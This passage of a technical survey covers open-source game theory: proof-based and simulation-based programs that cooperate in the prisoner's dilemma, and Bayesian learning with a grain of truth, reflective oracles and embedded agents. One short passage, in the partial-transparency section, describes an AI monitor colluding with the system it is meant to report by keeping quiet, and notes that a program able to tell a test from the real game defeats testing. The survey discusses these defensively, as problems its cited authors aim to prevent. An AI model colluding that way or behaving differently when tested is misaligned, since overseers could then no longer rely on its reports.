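The simplest such program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If Alice submitted anything else, Bob's CliqueBot would defect and she would get at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit CliqueBot.

But CliqueBot compares only the text of the programs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy would make both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. CliqueBots written in different programming languages would also defect against each other. Alice could give her program a list of other programs to cooperate with, but then she would have to guess what Bob might submit.

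### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can describe programs by encoding them as numbers.

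No program can exploit FairBot as long as everything Peano arithmetic proves about programs is true. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so whenever FairBot cooperates, its opponent does too. Bob can get 3, 1 or 0 against it, but never 5.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

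Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that Bob's does.

1. If A is provable, Bob's FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part separately. So if "A and B" is provable, both parts are true.
3. These two steps follow from the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove them. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then it is true.
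4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains Löb's theorem using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, both programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence is provable. Peano arithmetic can check the proof, so it can also prove that the sentence is provable, and therefore that both programs will cooperate. The programs will find that proof and cooperate. So if the sentence is provable, both programs cooperate, which is what the sentence states. This reasoning therefore proves the sentence, so it is provable and both programs cooperate.

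The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two CUPODs defect against each other because each finds a proof that the other will defect, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot.

FairBots can cooperate even if their mathematical axioms contradict each other. Suppose Alice's FairBot has the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Bob's has the extra axiom that it is inconsistent. Both programs still accept every proof in ordinary Peano arithmetic, which is all they need to cooperate. But Bob's false axiom makes his program exploitable. A program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction will always defect, but Bob's FairBot will "prove" that this program cooperates, and so will cooperate with it.

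Once the programs are running, causal reasoning seems to favour defection again, because what Alice's FairBot prints has no effect on what Bob's prints. Critch answers that no program can defect while Bob's FairBot cooperates with it, so Alice could never have got the payoff of 5.

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, since many things in the world could count as unconditional cooperators. A cold virus, for example, could be said to cooperate with its host by not mutating into something worse, but people don't feel obliged to help it spread in return.

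Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and is not exploitable. But it needs stronger axioms for the second proof. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof fails. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that the search fails requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove.

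### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. He proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate whenever k is large enough.

The bounded theorem applies to a series of statements, one for each value of k, such as "two FairBots with a budget of k characters cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that the statement is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the statement is provable for every k above some threshold, as long as f(k) grows fast enough. A proof about a budget of k must contain the number k, which takes about log k digits (20 binary digits if k is a million). The argument also needs proofs that other proofs exist, and these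 are longer than the originals. So f(k) must grow faster than the expanded length of a proof whose original length is proportional to log k. Critch expects the expanded length in practical systems to be roughly proportional to the original length, so f(k) would only have to grow faster than log k. FairBot uses its whole budget, so f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k.

The theorem does not give the value of k at which cooperation begins, and Levine lists finding it as an open problem. If the budget is too small, a program takes its default action. A CUPOD with a budget of ten characters cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. A FairBot with the same budget would defect against every opponent.

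The theorem also applies to programs that are not copies of each other. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, within its budget plus an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their budgets and allowances are large enough.

A program that searched for a proof by trying every possible string of characters would need time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that the order of the search does not affect the result, so two programs that tried the proof of their own cooperation first would finish almost immediately. This works well for programs that follow a common standard, but the more the programs differ, the harder it is to know which proof to try first.

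### Running the opponent

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if two such programs met, each would run the other without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's code to see how the opponent plays against it and copies that move.

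When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations has probability ε of ending at each step. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average, and more than 50 in about one case in 200. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

If ε is too large, Bob can do better by exploiting Alice's program than by cooperating with it. With the standard payoffs, he gets 3 if he always cooperates and an average of 1 + 4ε if he always defects, so constant defection gets him less when ε is below 1/2. But he could also submit a program that chooses at random. Alice's program copies the move from a separate run of Bob's program, which may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. If ε is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times out of six gets about 3.02 on average. No program can average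 more than 3 if ε is 1/3 or less.

Simulation is harder with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, and when ε is below 1/2 the simulations may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which limit how deeply simulations can be nested. The programs then finish with probability 1 and can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could force them down to. But the number of simulations grows so quickly with depth that, by default, the average running time is infinite when ε is small.

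### Whether different programs cooperate

Alice might submit a program that searches for proofs while Bob submits one that runs simulations. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two programs would still cooperate. Alice's program, FairBot, cooperates if there is a proof that Bob's program, ε-grounded FairBot, will cooperate. If Alice's program cooperates, Bob's will too, either immediately or by copying hers. So if "Bob's program cooperates" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

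Oesterheld proves similar results for PrudentBot and for a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Any two of these four programs cooperate with each other, if PrudentBot is changed slightly. An ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot must accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε rather than 1. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four.

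This is encouraging because developers who prefer different methods can still build programs that cooperate. But the proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length, and those limits matter for PrudentBot.

### A machine-checked framework

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) translates the theory with limited budgets into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the proof system met certain efficiency conditions, whereas Duclaux and colleagues specify one system and prove that it is efficient enough for two FairBots with large budgets to cooperate.

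They also settle an open problem by showing that when FairBot plays CUPOD with the same budget, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot into CUPOD, and turns any proof about the programs into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. FairBot must be the one that defects, because no opponent can exploit it.

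The framework determines the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs. The other nine outcomes depend on whether a program can prove, within its own budget, that another program's equally long search will fail. Such a proof is not always possible. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. It therefore defects, but no proof within its budget shows this.

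PrudentBot faces the same difficulty, because it has to prove that FairBot's search will fail against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues could give it stronger axioms for that proof, but these do not help if the proof exceeds the budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that a PrudentBot with a limited budget may defect against FairBot and against its own copies, depending on how short these proofs of failure can be. Nobody has yet worked out how short they can be, so the cooperation that Oesterheld proved for PrudentBot may not hold for programs that can be run.

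### What a proof cannot settle

FairBot defects whenever its search for a proof fails, even if its opponent would have cooperated. Suppose Alice has examined Bob's code and has credence 0.95 that it will cooperate, but cannot prove it. Her FairBot defects anyway, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof. Critch and colleagues see this as a benefit because it rewards people for writing programs that others can verify. That incentive is good when authors can write clearer code. But Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem, because Alice's program can run a network without proving anything about it.

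Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q. If q is 0.9 and budgets are large, two such programs both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time. But this only covers opponents that choose at random in a known way. The program still needs a proof, and Alice's uncertainty about an unfamiliar program usually doesn't come from this kind of randomness.

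Alice must also choose a program before she knows what Bob will submit, so her prior over opponents matters again. Suppose she is choosing between FairBot and PrudentBot. Bob might submit CooperateBot or a program that Duclaux and colleagues call TitForTatBot, which simulates how its opponent would treat CooperateBot and then treats the opponent the same way.

| Alice submits | Her payoff against CooperateBot | Her payoff against TitForTatBot |
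|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 |

If these are the only possibilities, she should submit PrudentBot when she thinks CooperateBot is more likely, and FairBot when she thinks TitForTatBot is. No program is best against every opponent, because someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues doubt that such spiteful programs would arise naturally, but that is also a belief about opponents. An agent that can rewrite itself as FairBot faces a similar choice, since it still has to predict how others would respond.

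Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds spread. From 1,000 random starting mixtures, every population reached full cooperation and had FairBot present at the end. They then added two "troll" programs, one that cooperates with everyone except FairBot and one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 percent. FairBot therefore did well without the players needing to predict one another, but only against the programs the researchers chose to include.

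### Between full access and none

Real agents will often know something about each other's programs without seeing all the code. Bob might be able to test Alice's program, or know only which company made it. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program receives a probability distribution over its opponent's possible programs. This distribution depends on the program the opponent actually submitted. A caution level determines how the program uses the distribution. At a level of 0.8, FairBot cooperates if at least 80 percent of the probability falls on programs it would cooperate with. FairBot is then no longer safe from exploitation, because the real opponent may be a program it would not cooperate with.

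Partial information does not help if players can hide their defections. Suppose Alice could replace any program she submits with one that looks the same to Bob's program but makes a different choice, and Bob could do the same. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the players can then sustain only the equilibria of the original game, unless they choose their programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. Testing Alice's program is therefore not enough if the program can distinguish a test from the real game.

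In their experiments, the distributions gave more probability to programs similar to the real opponent. The researchers measured similarity by either behavior or code structure. They defined transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium among the same eight programs.

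| Caution level | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 percent | 7 percent |
| 0.6 | 29 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.7 | 44 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.8 | 48 percent | 57 percent |
| 0.9 | 66 percent | 79 percent |
| 1.0 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. Programs that require certainty need full access to the code to cooperate, but moderately cautious ones can cooperate with much less.

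The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of the standard ones. They also depend on the assumption that proofs of a failed search are too long to fit the budget. If those proofs do fit, cooperation still appears when transparency is high, but each caution level no longer has a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues mainly want to prevent this kind of cooperation. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, it may cooperate by keeping quiet instead. Their results suggest that limiting what the two systems can learn about each other would make such collusion harder.

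The model is less informative about players who disagree, because both programs form their beliefs by the same rule and never assign any other program a higher probability than the real opponent. Alice could misjudge Bob far worse if her information pointed to the wrong program or if his program were not on her list.

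## When the true opponent is not among the hypotheses

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of opponents to which she gives some probability. Bayesian learning moves credence between these hypotheses but cannot raise a credence of zero, so an agent who gives no probability to her real opponent will never identify him. Her prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players really do.

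### What a grain of truth guarantees

The main positive result is about games that players repeat forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every move, starts with some belief about the others' strategies, and plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players come to predict each other accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Unlike Aumann's theorem, this one does not require a common prior, so Alice and Bob can start with very different beliefs as long as neither has ruled out the other's actual strategy.

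The proof relies on the fact that an agent cannot keep being surprised by something she considered possible. Suppose, for simplicity, that Bob's strategy involves no randomness, and that Alice gives it a credence of 1 percent. The probability she gave in advance to his moves so far is then always at least 1 percent, because his real strategy alone contributes that much. Each time she gives 90 percent or less to the move he then makes, that probability shrinks by at least a tenth. Forty-four such reductions would take it below 1 percent, so this can happen at most 43 times, even in an endless game. If her initial credence were one in a million, the limit would be 131. When Bob's strategy is random, she learns his probabilities instead of his exact moves.

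Alice can learn to predict what Bob does in the situations that arise and still be wrong about how he would respond to a move she never makes, so their strategies may not form a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer therefore show only that some Nash equilibrium leads to nearly the same moves as the players actually make. They construct it by replacing what each player would do in situations that never arise with what the other player expected them to do.

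### A class that contains its own best responses

The theorem is useful only if players can have a grain of truth without already knowing each other's strategies. In Kalai and Lehrer's example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes that the other plans to cooperate for some number of rounds n, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. n can be zero, which means always defecting, or infinite.

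Suppose a payoff is worth 90 percent as much if it comes one round later, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total and a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30. Alice has credence 1/2 that Bob's plan has no limit, 1/4 that his n is zero, 1/8 that it is one, 1/16 that it is two, and so on. Once either player has defected, she expects Bob to defect forever, so she should too. She therefore only has to choose how long to keep cooperating if Bob does, so her best response is also a plan of this kind.

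| Rounds Alice plans to cooperate | Her expected total payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 15.7 |
| No limit | 20.5 |

If she defects at once, she gets 5 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, an average of 4, and then 1 per round, which adds 9. If she sets no limit, she gets 30 if Bob has none either and about 10.9 on average if he has one. Cooperating without a limit is best, and it becomes more attractive with each round in which Bob cooperates. If Bob has the same prior, he reaches the same conclusion and they cooperate forever, each having given the other's real plan a credence of 1/2.

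A more suspicious prior can lead to permanent defection. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure that Bob will cooperate for exactly five rounds, and she divides the other 10 percent as before. Her best response is to cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth, one round before she expects him to. If Bob has the same prior, both defect in the fifth round. Although each had given this only about one chance in 600, both correctly expect permanent defection from then on. The theorem also holds if only Bob is suspicious. He then exploits Alice in the fifth round, she defects from the sixth on, and neither is surprised again.

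### Adding tit-for-tat

The class in this example contains no plan that forgives. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that adding tit-for-tat breaks the grain of truth, because the best response is no longer in the class. For example, suppose Alice has 20 percent credence that Bob plays tit-for-tat and 78 percent that he always defects, and divides the remaining 2 percent among the other plans. The table shows her total payoffs.

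| Alice's plan | Tit-for-tat (20%) | Always defects (78%) | Other plans (2%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until Bob defects | 30 | 9 | At most 30 | At most 13.6 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 14 | 10.9 |
| Defect once, then make peace if Bob cooperated | 29.3 | 10 | 12.3 | 13.9 |

The third plan is the cautious one from the 11-round game, in which Alice tests Bob by defecting first. Here she stops cooperating if he is still defecting in her second round of cooperation. This plan is her best response, but it is not in the class, because the original plans never cooperate after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

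Some priors don't cause this problem. If Alice gave tit-for-tat a probability of 10 percent and divided the rest as in the first example, her best response would still be to cooperate until Bob defected. But the larger class, unlike the original, does not contain the best response to every prior over its members.

If Bob has the same beliefs as Alice in the table, both defect in the first round. The only player on either list who does that is the one who always defects, so each becomes certain of facing such a player, and they defect forever. Each would have switched to cooperating if the other had cooperated first.

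### Why adding hypotheses may not help

Bob could repair his list by adding the plan that Alice actually follows, but this may change his own best response. If he moves 4 percentage points of credence from "always defects" to Alice's plan, he should open with cooperation, because she will go on to cooperate with someone who does. His best response is now tit-for-tat. Alice's list must then include what Bob will do, which may change her plan again. In this case the process can stop, because her list already includes tit-for-tat. In general, each addition can create a new best response that the other player must add in turn.

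Matching pennies shows how the process can go on. In each round, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match, while Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The best response is then to keep track of the other's moves and bet on the more common one. But a player who does this is not showing heads with a fixed probability, so both are wrong about each other. If Alice adds players who keep track to her hypotheses, her best response is to outguess them, and Bob then needs to consider players who outguess. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about. Two agents learning about each other cannot both meet that requirement.

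Alice also cannot avoid the problem by considering every possible strategy. For any method of forecasting Bob's next move, some strategy for Bob always makes the move that the method rates less likely, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round. Therefore, no prior lets Alice learn to predict every opponent, and she has to leave some out.

### Two impossibility theorems

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proves that this difficulty arises in many repeated games. In these games, if players have suitably broad beliefs and play best responses to them, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) proves a stronger version that also covers players who choose at random or play only approximate best responses.

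The theorem concerns the list of strategies that each player considers possible for the other. Nachbar would like these lists to meet three requirements. Players who stick to strategies on the lists should learn to predict each other. The lists should be diverse, so that if a strategy is on one of them, simple variants are too, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. And each player should have at least a nearly best response on the list that the other player holds about her. Nachbar proved that no lists meet all three requirements if either of the following is true:

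- Neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does, and the players are impatient enough.
- Each player can be held to a worse result when the opponent knows her action than when she knows how the opponent will choose. The players can then have any degree of patience.

Matching pennies satisfies the second condition, as do rock-paper-scissors and many games in which the players want to coordinate.

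The proof uses the fact that for every fixed strategy Alice might use in matching pennies, Bob has one that beats it in every round. Nachbar calls this the strategy's evil twin. If Alice learned to predict the evil twin, she would see that she was losing and should change. Her strategy can therefore be a best response only if her beliefs would keep her from learning to predict its evil twin. But a diverse list includes the evil twin, and under the first requirement she must be able to learn to predict everything on the list.

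The 1996 working version of Nachbar's first paper has an example in which each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin. A best response is to show either side in the first round and then bet forever that the other player will repeat their first move. If Alice and Bob both do this, one of them wins every round from the second onwards. The loser has seen both heads and tails, which only the fair coin could produce, and so stays certain that the other player is random, however many times that player repeats the same move. Every strategy does equally well against a fair coin, so the loser has no reason to change.

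This theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is better whatever the other player does in that round, so a very impatient player has a simple best response, always defecting, which any reasonable list would include. The theorem does not apply to patient players either, because each can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. But a given list can still fail, as the tit-for-tat example shows.

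Agents can also do badly when the true opponent is among their hypotheses. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other cooperates with a fixed unknown probability, whatever has happened before. Neither expects to influence the other, so both always defect, and each correctly learns that the other's probability of cooperating is about zero. Their beliefs match each other's behavior only because they left out every player who would have rewarded cooperation.

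Foster and Young proved a different theorem in 2001, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. It assumes that chance slightly alters each player's payoffs, by amounts drawn from a continuous range. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. After such a change the probability of a tie is zero, so the players do not randomise. If they could predict each other, the one about to lose would switch. They therefore fail to predict each other, and their play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. The argument depends on a game whose equilibrium requires randomness. In a prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection would remain an equilibrium after small changes to the payoffs, and players could easily learn to predict it.

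Nachbar's theorem shows that broad-minded beliefs are not enough to guarantee successful learning, though it does not show that learning must fail. To guarantee success, players' beliefs must already be partly adapted to each other before the game begins. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for too much. Players need to be able to learn only the strategies that a rational opponent would use, not everything on a diverse list, and Norman shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. This seems a fair reply when players know that they are all rational, but it helps Alice less if she does not know how Bob reasons. For a long time, the only known classes with a grain of truth were small ones like Kalai and Lehrer's, but researchers have since built a very large one using a device called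 a reflective oracle.

### Players who never discover their mistake

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player with the wrong hypotheses may never notice, because her predictions may never fail. Suppose Alice is 95 percent sure that Bob always defects, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that he cooperates until she defects and then defects in every later round. Bob has the same beliefs about Alice. A payoff is again worth 90 percent as much if it comes one round later.

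| Alice's plan | Bob always defects (95%) | Bob never forgives (5%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until Bob defects | 9 | 30 | 10.05 |
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 10.20 |

Defecting is slightly better because her credence in the cooperative Bob is below 1/17, or about 5.9 percent. Both players defect in the first round, and each becomes certain that the other always defects.

Both are wrong, because each has adopted the plan of defecting for two rounds and then copying the other's last move. This plan is a best response to their beliefs. It differs from always defecting only if the other player cooperates after the first round, and neither believes that this can happen once they have defected. Both players happen to be willing to forgive, and neither expects this to lower their payoff.

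Alice expects that cooperating in the second round would get her 0 in that round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 9 in total, compared with 10 if she keeps defecting. In fact, Bob would copy her in the third round, and if she kept cooperating she would get 27. Neither of them ever tries cooperating, so they both defect forever, and every move confirms what they already believe.

Giving the truth a small credence would not necessarily have led them to cooperate. If Alice had credence y after the first round that Bob was willing to forgive, she would expect 27y + 9(1 − y) from trying to cooperate. This exceeds the 10 she would expect from defecting only if y is above 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. If y is 3 percent, her prior contains a grain of truth, but she still defects. A forgiving Bob defects as long as she does, just like a Bob who always defects, so her credence never changes.

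This outcome is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Alice predicts every move correctly, and permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, since neither player can gain by cooperating with someone who always defects. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions and play that resembles some equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be a bad one. Leike notes that a later convergence result also does not imply that the players will end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that the outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

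Patience can make up for a low credence. If Alice valued a payoff one round later 99 percent as much as one now, she would try cooperating whenever y was above about half a percent, because she would have more to gain from lasting cooperation. But if her credence is exactly zero, trying won't seem worthwhile to her, however patient she is.

Patience also does not help when a player fears that experimenting will cause permanent harm. Leike describes two players of matching pennies who do not know what game they are playing. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and wins two thirds of the time. The other always shows heads and wins the remaining third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior gives a very high probability to getting nothing ever again if that player changes routine, so neither does. Both priors contain a grain of truth,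 yet the players never approach a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that players know their own payoffs.

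## Priors that include the other reasoner, and rules that do without one

Alice may never complete her list of possible opponents by adding them one at a time. She could instead use a class of hypotheses large enough to include agents who reason with that same class, or a learning method that works even when no hypothesis describes Bob completely.

### Reflective oracles

If Alice's prediction of Bob depends on his prediction of her, a program that tried to calculate both could run forever. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about such programs. Given a program and a number p, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. If the program might never finish, the oracle can count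 the missing probability towards either output.

To show why the oracle needs randomness, Leike and colleagues use a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

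- If q is less than 1/2, the program is more likely to output 1. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
- If q is more than 1/2, the program is more likely to output 0. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question by tossing a fair coin.

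Players can use the oracle to find best responses. In matching pennies, Alice can ask whether heads has a higher expected payoff than tails, then act on the answer. If the two are equally good, the oracle may randomise for her. This also limits Nachbar's evil twin, which can query the oracle for the probability that Alice shows heads but cannot expect to beat her more than half the time if that probability is one half.

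### What the oracle achieves

Leike and colleagues used this device to build a class of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could follow, as well as best responses to a wide range of priors over the class itself. Players who use such priors therefore have a grain of truth about each other. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, point out that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supply one, showing that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over the class approach a Nash equilibrium in any known game that they repeat forever, meaning that eventually neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

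As with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, that equilibrium may still be permanent defection.

If the players do not know the game either, best responses are not enough, because a player who believes that changing her routine would go badly may never test that belief. The results for unknown games therefore use Thompson sampling. Alice picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to her credence in it, and acts for a while as though it were true. She then updates her credences and picks again.

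Suppose Alice has a 3 percent credence that Bob, who has been defecting, would cooperate again if she did. Her best response might be to defect forever, as in the earlier example. With Thompson sampling, she acts on this hypothesis about once in 33 picks, so she eventually tests it. But she will also sometimes act on the hypothesis that Bob cooperates whatever she does, and defect even if Bob actually never forgives a defection. Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. prove that players who all use Thompson sampling over the class approach a Nash equilibrium in any unknown game that a computer could run.

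No program can calculate a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer. Their program works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it assigns rounded answers to the first k questions, runs the programs those questions are about for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If it finds one, it goes back and tries different answers. Answers that have passed a million stages could still fail at the next, so nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

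A player with a deadline could therefore get an answer from this program but would not know how far off it might be. The oracle shows that Alice and Bob can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but it does not give them a practical way to form those beliefs.

### Agents who predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues assume that each player treats the others' strategies as independent draws from the class, so Alice's own choice gives her no evidence about Bob's choice in the same round. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this assumption. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including a policy for the agent herself and for everyone else. The agent predicts her own actions along with everything else she will observe, and she treats each action she takes as evidence about which universe she is in. They call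 her an embedded Bayesian agent, and she reasons evidentially when she compares actions.

Alice's prior favours simple universes, and each extra bit of description halves a universe's weight. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe Alice's policy and another 100 to describe an unrelated policy for Bob. A universe containing both has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰. If Bob uses the same policy as Alice, the description is only slightly longer than 100 bits, so the weight is close to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always links an agent's policy to her surroundings, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and surroundings. They think similar agents are common in practice, because developers may build several agents from one base model, and agents with the same task may find similar solutions.

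By this argument, a copy is more probable than any one unrelated policy, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated policies of the same length, and together they may be more probable than the copy. Alice's credence that Bob is a copy therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify "and the other player is the same". If it takes ten, her credence is about one in a thousand. The number of bits depends on the description language, so simplicity alone does not give her a definite credence.

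### How similarity can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates for the sake of later rounds. Alice has some credence that Bob's policy is exactly the same as hers, and otherwise treats it as an independent draw from her prior over policies. Bob has the same beliefs about her. The two will always act alike, but they do not know this.

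Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a 20 percent credence that the other is a copy. Their prior over policies gives 10 percent to always defecting, and under the other 90 percent, each move is equally likely to be cooperation or defection. By the earlier calculation, Alice cooperates when her credence that Bob is a copy is above (1 + g)/(3 + g), where g is the probability that an unlinked Bob would cooperate in that round.

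| Round | Credence that the other is a copy | Chance that an unlinked player cooperates | Credence needed | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 45 percent | 42 percent | Defect |
| 2 | 31 percent | 41 percent | 41 percent | Defect |
| 3 | 43 percent | 35 percent | 40 percent | Cooperate |
| 4 | 69 percent | 50 percent | 43 percent | Cooperate |

In the first round, a copy of Alice would certainly match her defection, while an unlinked Bob would match it 55 percent of the time. The match therefore raises her credence from 20 to 31 percent. Each further match raises it more, and the credence she needs to cooperate never exceeds one half, so once they start cooperating, they cooperate in every later round.

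If both had started with a credence below 1/21, or about 5 percent, they would have defected forever. The matches would still have raised their credence that they were copies, but not far enough, because two players who always defect would match just as well. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the credence needed is one half in every round. With the same prior, their players would start cooperating in the fourth round. To cooperate at all, they would need an initial credence above 1/11.

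If the players instead gave no credence to being copies, they would defect in every round. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with independent beliefs behave like ordinary Bayesian agents, and in known repeated games they approach ordinary Nash equilibria. Self-prediction changes what an embedded agent does only if her prior links her policy to Bob's.

### Two kinds of embedded equilibrium

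Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions. Each player's policy must be best given her own beliefs, including her beliefs about what her actions indicate. Those beliefs must also assign the right probabilities to everything that actually happens, though they can be wrong about what would accompany an action that nobody takes. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions if each player believes that her own defection would coincide with the other's, but permanent defection can meet them too.

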